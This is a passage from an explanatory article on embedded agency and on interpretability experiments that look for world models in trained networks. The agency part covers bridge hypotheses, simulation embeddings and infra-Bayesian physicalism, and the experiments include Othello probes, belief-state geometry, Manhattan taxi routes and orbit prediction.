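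The main example is a towel thrown over the agent's camera. From the agent's point of view, "all my pixels are black" is a very simple event, so it takes few bits to add an exception to a hypothesis, such as "when all my pixels are black, the laws of physics change". If the exception adds 10 bits, the hypothesis with the exception starts with about a thousandth of the probability of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. If the hypothesis instead described the universe from no particular point of view, the exception would have to pick out this camera from everything else in the universe, which would take far more bits.

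A defender of AIXI can reply that a predictor makes up for a thousand missing bits after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that learning to act can take much longer. An agent rewarded only for entering the correct *n*-digit password may need 10ⁿ tries, although the password takes only about 3.3*n* bits to describe. They also worry that an intelligent being in another universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and make the bridge to the simulation simpler than the bridge to the real world. The agent would then be convinced it was in the simulation, and the being could manipulate it.

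### Searching for the agent's program

Another approach is to search the modelled world for the agent's own program. If some process in the world runs that program, that process is the agent, and its inputs are the agent's observations. This requires defining what it means for a world to contain a program, and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize.

He also describes how an agent can exclude itself by accident. Suppose an agent considers only worlds that a computer can simulate in at most *t* steps per turn. Working through all these worlds takes the agent more than *t* steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains the agent also takes more than *t* steps. The agent therefore assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

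A proposal from an online forum for alignment researchers treats both the agent A and the world model M as Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a finite list of states. At each step it reads one cell, and its state determines what to write there, whether to move left, move right or stay, and which state comes next. The proposal sets these requirements:

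- The agent may stop existing.
- The agent runs alongside the rest of the world, which doesn't pause while the agent thinks.
- Something may interrupt the agent in the middle of a calculation.
- A computer can find the agent in M, or establish that it isn't there, in a reasonable time.
- The answer depends on what the agent computes, and not on how somebody wrote its program.

The strictest definition is the simulation embedding, a relation that gives states of A partners among the states of M. Every starting state of A must have a partner. Write α for a step, meaning the symbol read, the symbol written and the movement. If *p* has the partner *q*, then

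whenever A goes from *p* to *p*′ by α, M goes from *q* to some partner *q*′ of *p*′ by α

For example, suppose A copies the symbol in one cell into the next cell, returns and stops. M then contains a section that does exactly this. Once M enters that section, nothing else can happen until it finishes. So an anvil can fall before or after the agent copies the symbol, but not while it is copying.

The weak simulation embedding relaxes the condition. M must still take the step α from *q*, but it doesn't have to arrive at a partner of *p*′ immediately, as long as some path through M's states leads there. Other events can happen along the way, and other paths may leave the agent and never return, so M can include an anvil that interrupts the copying.

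A computer can find either kind of embedding quickly. It starts with every possible pair of states, deletes any pair that violates the condition, and repeats until no more pairs need deleting. An embedding exists if every starting state of A still has a partner.

The weak definition is too easy to satisfy, however. For each of the two symbols, a state specifies one of six combinations of writing and moving, so there are only 36 kinds of state, not counting those in which a machine stops. If M has at least one state of each kind, and a path leads from every state to every other, then every possible agent has a weak simulation embedding in M. We can pair each of the agent's states with a state of M of the same kind, and a path always leads to the state paired with the agent's next one. The definition doesn't require M to follow these paths given the symbols actually on its tape.

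The stricter definition has a related gap, because M may contain a perfect copy of the agent that it never runs. Requiring M to reach the copy would close the gap, but no general procedure can determine whether a Turing machine ever reaches a given state.

Both definitions also fail the last requirement, because they depend on how somebody wrote the agent's program. The proposal therefore considers a version up to equivalence, in which M needs a weak simulation embedding of any machine that computes the same function as A. Nobody can compute whether such an embedding exists in general. To see why, let M be a world that stops after one step without changing anything. A is equivalent to something in M only if A leaves every input unchanged. Now take any program T, and let A work as follows:

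1. On receiving the number *n*, run T for *n* steps.
2. If T is still running, return *n* unchanged.
3. If T has stopped, return *n* + 1.

A always finishes, and it leaves every input unchanged exactly when T runs forever. A general test for embeddings up to equivalence would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can determine this, so no general test for embeddings up to equivalence exists either.

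### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's theory also starts from the agent's program. Under this theory, a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program returned something else. The theory doesn't require the world to contain a copy of the program's states.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent represents uncertainty. A Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. If the distributions in the set give an event different probabilities, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. Vanessa Kosoy developed this approach for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. If the environment matches any member of the set, the agent's expected result is at least as good as the worst case it calculated.

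A physicalist hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world, which each hypothesis may describe in its own ontology, and what every program returns. The two are connected. For example, someone who doesn't know the result of a calculation also doesn't know which number will appear on the computer's screen, but knows that the number will match the result.

Suppose the agent's program receives the input "cold" and returns "on" or "off". To keep the case small, let the only physical fact be whether a heater is running. The agent compares what the heater would do for each output:

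| Hypothesis | Probability the heater runs, if the program returns "on" | Probability the heater runs, if it returns "off" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program controls the heater | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A timer controls the heater | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The program controls the heater through a switch that turns it on 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each physical state. With the faulty switch, a running heater contributes 0 and a heater that is off contributes 0.3, so the overlap is 0.3. Under the first hypothesis, the two outputs lead to different worlds, so the world certainly runs the program on the input "cold". Under the second, nothing physical indicates that it does. Under the third, the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

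The first hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will observe "cold", without a separate bridge. Kosoy gives a similar example in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A hypothesis predicts that an agent will see a red room if the world would look different depending on which hand the agent's program would lift if it saw a red room.

The bridge transform is the general form of this comparison. Let Φ be the set of physical states and Γ the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. The transform turns a belief about Φ × Γ into a belief about

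Φ × 2^Γ × Γ

where 2^Γ is the collection of all subsets of Γ. The added part is the set of assignments that remain possible given what the physical world reveals. With the heater under the program's control, a running heater leaves only "on". With the timer, both outputs remain. The set can also carry partial information. If a lamp lights up exactly when two programs return the same answer, the lamp reveals whether they agree, but not what either returns.

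The comparison requires the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about what the program returns. If the agent were already certain that a program returns 4, it would have no other case to compare, and the world would count as running the program whatever happened in it.

The theory handles the anvil without special rules. If an anvil destroys the agent, the world runs the agent's program on its history up to the impact, but not on any history that extends past it. The agent can also care about what happens afterwards, because Kosoy and Appel define its goals in terms of which computations the world runs. They suggest that an agent that wants diamonds should value simulations of the physics that people used to define "diamond". The goal would then still apply if the agent's ontology changed.

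One of the theory's harder consequences to accept is that it doesn't count copies, so it doesn't distinguish a world that runs the agent's program on a given history once from one that runs it eighty times. Kosoy defends this in the interview with Filan by arguing that it is unclear what counts as a copy. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or one with thicker wires, also counts as more than one.

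The criterion also does not distinguish an agent from an accurate prediction of one. If someone works out on paper what the agent's program would return and sets the heater accordingly, the heater depends on the program's output, so the world counts as running the program. Kosoy and Appel partly limit this for agents with false memories by having an agent take responsibility for its response to a history only if the world also ran its program on every earlier part of that history.

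A more serious objection is that the theory applies only to agents that never regard an additional computation as bad, whereas many people would prefer that nobody simulate a mind in agony. The bridge transform can establish that a computation runs but not that it doesn't, so an agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume that the world is running any computation it dislikes. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the theory seems to impose odd constraints on an agent's goals.

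It is also unclear how much simpler the hypotheses become. Each one has to include how the heater depends on the program, which a sceptic could call the old bridge renamed. When Filan asked how much work this takes, Kosoy answered that the agent starts with every kind of dependence and narrows them down with evidence, favouring simple hypotheses. Their paper doesn't define the measure of simplicity this requires, and they had not proved that such agents learn faster than agents with bridges.

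### What each proposal needs and excludes

| Proposal | Given in advance | Excludes accidental matches? | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | the agent's stream of observations | only by penalizing complicated bridges | depends on the hypotheses; not with AIXI's |
| Simulation embedding | the agent's program | partly; an unused copy counts | yes |
| Weak simulation embedding | the agent's program | no | yes |
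| Embedding up to equivalence | the function the agent computes | no | no |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | the agent's program, actions and observations | excludes rocks, but not predictions of the agent | in small finite cases; not with a prior like AIXI's |

All of these proposals leave open where in the world the agent is, but each still assumes some boundary between the agent and the world. Even Kosoy and Appel begin with a fixed list of possible actions and observations. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further with a theory whose most extreme form treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. To Wyeth and Hutter, this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. According to Soares, the theory also requires someone to supply a probability distribution over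 environments, which is much of what a theory of learning should provide.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism excludes Putnam's rock because the rock would pass through the same states whatever the program returned. This works only if the agent's hypothesis connects physics and programs correctly. If the hypothesis falsely made the rock's states depend on the program, the agent would find itself in the rock, so it still needs evidence and a preference for simplicity.

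In the heated room, a bridge that covers actions as well as observations rules out the original accidental match, because the agent's "on" action switches the heater, not the air.

A match that pairs *h* with the heater, *t* with the sensor and *s* with the memory is also possible. It satisfies the condition on causal paths because the heater affects the sensor through the air. With the agent's original numbers, this match is off by 0.16 when the heater is on, compared with 0.10 for the intended match. But suppose the agent takes *s* to be its own record, keeps the error of 0.1 between *t* and *s*, and adjusts the other numbers until the model predicts its records. The probability that *t* is warm then becomes 0.74 with the heater on and 0.10 with it off, which is exactly right for the sensor but wrong for the air.

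## Experiments: looking for world models in trained networks

A model of the air and a model of the sensor can make the same predictions for a long time, so watching an agent in ordinary conditions may not reveal which one it has. Researchers can learn more by training a neural network on a small artificial world. They can record every state of that world and every number inside the network, then alter those numbers and see how the output changes.

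### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room in all its detail, and the candidate world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Four functions connect them:

- α turns the state of the room into the camera image that the network receives.
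- f₁ turns the image into the network's internal state.
- g reads a position on the floor plan from that internal state.
- φ goes directly from the room to the robot's position on the floor plan.

The network contains the world model if both routes from the room to the floor plan give the same position. For every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Causal abstraction also requires two routes to give the same result, but here one of them runs through the network. Real networks make mistakes, so approximate agreement is enough.

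If any functions were allowed, every network would meet the condition, because someone could pick any g and define φ as the result of the longer route. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to be simple, in a sense the researcher fixes beforehand. Often g must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the network's activity plus a constant. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, φ may only have to be a function that a person can understand.

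Further tests exclude trivial cases. For example, a hallway might have a window and a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A network receives the positions of the switches and whether it is daytime, and outputs whether there is enough light to read. Let M be the state of the lamp, and suppose that a linear function g correctly computes M from the activations of a middle layer.

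The model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the input gives M. The lamp's state meets this condition because no weighted sum of the switch positions gives it. Daylight would fail because it is one of the inputs, and the agent's memory in the heated room would fail because it only copies the sensor.

The model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could compute M from the output. The lamp's state also meets this condition, because by day the network outputs "yes" whether the lamp is on or off. If the task had been to report the state of the lamp, finding that state in the network would be unsurprising.

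The model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. Let f₂ turn an internal state z into the output, and let h pick out the aspect of interest. Then some function φ₂ must satisfy

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

At night the answer depends only on the lamp. If a researcher changes the middle layer until g outputs "off", the answer should become "no". If later layers did not use g's inputs, g would be just as accurate, but the change would not affect the answer. Because the lamp matters only at night, this is what Li and colleagues call a local world model. They suspect that such a model is the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

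Showing that a model learned a representation is hard, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear patterns for relations such as country and capital. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates inside language models. Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned these representations rather than received them in the data.

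The definition covers only states of the world and doesn't require the network to represent how actions change them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model more strictly, as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained networks of the kind used for language models to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They gave the networks only the names of squares, such as "C5", with no description of the rules or the board.

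A network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a network trained on about 112,000 games by human experts, and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the trained networks' low error rates, because another network, whose training data left out every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

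The researchers then trained probes to read from the networks' activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because a flexible enough probe could work out the board from the moves by itself, much as the alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues can compute a whole algorithm. When the two-layer probe read the untrained network, it still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so it was not working out the board by itself.

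A probe may find information that the network does not use. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity of the network trained on random games until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it. The network had never encountered such boards in training, so it could not have memorized the right moves for them.

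The linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict the wrong variables. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75%. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's. Like the rule for the hallway lamp, this can't be expressed as a weighted sum. So whether a network has a linear model of the board depends on how the researcher describes the board.

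With the right variables, a much simpler intervention worked. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by pushing the network's activity along the direction the probe had found for "mine" or "yours". The moves then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

The colours of the discs count as "learned" because they depend on the moves in a complicated way, but which squares are occupied does not, since a square is occupied as soon as its name appears in the list of moves. The board as a whole is emergent because different boards can allow the same legal moves.

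The network seems to use its internal board together with other methods to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network increasingly often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its whole board was right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

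Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in a test they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so the network never has to represent uncertainty about it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied processes whose state an observer can't always determine.

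One of their examples endlessly repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern can use Bayes' rule to work out what comes next:

| Digits seen | Next in the pattern | Chance the next digit is 0 | Chance the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all three equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | the 0 or the 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |
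| 0, 1 | certainly the random digit | 0.5 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit. An ideal predictor still has to keep them apart, because they lead to different predictions later. Shai and colleagues asked whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol also keep such beliefs apart.

The researchers first used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the ideal beliefs together form a fractal. A linear probe found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional final layer where the activity formed nearly the same fractal. The match also held for the 80% of cases not used to train the probe. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to the inputs, the probe mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not created the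 fractal itself.

A second process produces two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal predictor of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The probe could read the beliefs only from all the layers together.

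Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to update its predictions. They also point out that a hand-built network solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. Even when a probe succeeds, more than one hidden process could have produced the data, as in the example of the jammed heater.

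### An incoherent map of Manhattan

A behavioural test looks only at a network's outputs. The usual one checks whether the next predicted move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that a program can do well on this test without any model of the board. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

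Their own tests rely on a theorem about worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, two sequences of moves lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. When they lead to different states, the shortest continuation that is legal after only one of them may be long. A coherent network should therefore treat sequences alike when they lead to the same state and distinguish them when they don't.

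Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varying traffic, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Treats same state alike | Tells different states apart |
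|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect score in the last two columns is 1. The low scores in the last column result partly from the training data, since a network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a low probability to legal turns that lengthen the route.

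The test of whether the network treats two routes to the same state alike is also very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if it rejected any of them after the other. A network that accepted each continuation independently 97.7% of the time would score 0.50, and at 93% it would score about 0.11.

A few random mistakes can't explain all the results, however. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk network. The map contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one.

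Incoherence also affected the networks' performance on detours. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys fell to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk network produced valid journeys almost every time under the same conditions.

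The researchers also gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about what could follow, and it scored only 0.21 for treating the same state alike. The models tested are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

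### Why tests of one network can disagree

Suppose a layer of a network trained on taxi routes stores both the current intersection and the street by which the taxi arrived, and later layers use both to choose a turn. A probe can read the intersection perfectly. An intervention that changes the stored intersection also changes the next turn, which shows that the network uses it. But the network may still choose different turns after two routes that reach the same intersection by different streets, and it would then fail the test for coherence.

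Other combinations are possible. The "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B passed a causal abstraction test, although the model apparently didn't need it. A network might also behave perfectly while storing the state in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks from the original study:

| Measure | Expert games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error of a two-layer probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
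| Treats same board alike | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Tells different boards apart | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Games legal throughout, without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Games legal throughout, with 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |

Probes can read most of the board from both networks, but only the one trained on random games behaves coherently. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so a random detour quickly leads outside it. The order of the moves may also help identify the player or style of play. If so, treating two routes to the same board differently could improve the network's predictions of expert moves, even though it misrepresents the rules.

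Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* says that today's generative AI systems learn "bags of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, instead of coherent world models. This description fits the taxi networks trained on shortest routes well, but not the Othello network trained on random games, though that network also seems to use shortcuts late in the game.

### Orbits and forces

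Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces on them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws. They reasoned that if a network has a world model, it should use that model when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their test works as follows:

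1. Choose a new quantity that depends only on the state of the world.
2. Train the network a little further, on a small set of examples of this quantity.
3. Check its answers on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should typically get different ones.
4. Repeat with many other quantities, to see which distinctions the network generally relies on.

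A network trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when it was then trained to predict new quantities, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They then trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they instead trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's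 law in every sample.

This comparison gives the second model an advantage, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.5% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the network received positions rounded to about 1.4% of that distance. The network may therefore have been unable to infer the planets' masses, which it needed to predict the force. But that alone would not explain a formula that doesn't include distance.

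Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello, using networks they trained on 20 million games. They assigned a 0 or 1 to each board at random and gave the networks a few examples to learn from. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer, the type of network in the original study, scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The transformer's score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62 with training. Four other types of network became better at treating the same board alike with training.

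When the researchers trained a network to report the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In the random-label test, the networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The networks seem to have grouped boards by what mattered for their original task.

These results are compatible with the accurate probes of Nanda and colleagues. A layer can contain the whole board along with much other information, such as the set of legal moves, and a network learning from a few examples may rely on whatever is easiest to use. The networks may also differ in quality, since the new ones chose a legal move only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original.

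### Words and their surroundings

Researchers have also looked in language models for the connection between a word and what it refers to. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the same thing appears in two forms, once as part of the surroundings and once as an ordinary word. For example, a model receives evidence of a horse and then has to predict the word "horse" in a sentence. The researchers compared cases where the evidence did and didn't match the word, and used causal tests to find which parts of the model made the connection.

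They located it mainly in the middle layers, where attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) bring the evidence to the position where the model predicts the word. They found a similar pattern in dialogues about images and in more than one type of network, but not in a simpler recurrent network. No one had trained the models specifically to connect words with evidence.

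These tests show how a model uses one part of its input to predict another, but not whether the word "horse" refers to horses or only to the evidence the model receives about them, since the two always occur together in the model's input.

### What designed worlds leave untested

The same ambiguity affects the Othello network. Its activity matches the board, but it also matches what the list of moves implies about the board. These never differ in the experiments, because the researchers compute the board from the list. If two people played with real discs and someone wrote down one move incorrectly, a network given only the written list would represent the board the list implies, not the one on the table. As with the air and the sensor, an experiment can distinguish the two only if some observations are wrong.

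In a designed world, researchers also know which variables to look for. Even so, the first linear probes for the Othello board failed because they were trained to detect "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". A network trained on the real world could use variables that nobody has thought of. When researchers have no list of the true variables, a probe might fail either because the network has no model or because they have described the world in the wrong terms.

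These networks also didn't have to model themselves. During training, the Othello network's predictions had no effect on the games it saw, and nothing that happened on the board could damage its hardware. The network is more like Alexei playing his video game than Emmy, who is part of her environment. To test an embedded agent in the same way, researchers would need a world that contains the agent's own memory and sensors. They could then look for variables that represent the memory and sensors, and check how changing those variables affects the agent's plans.
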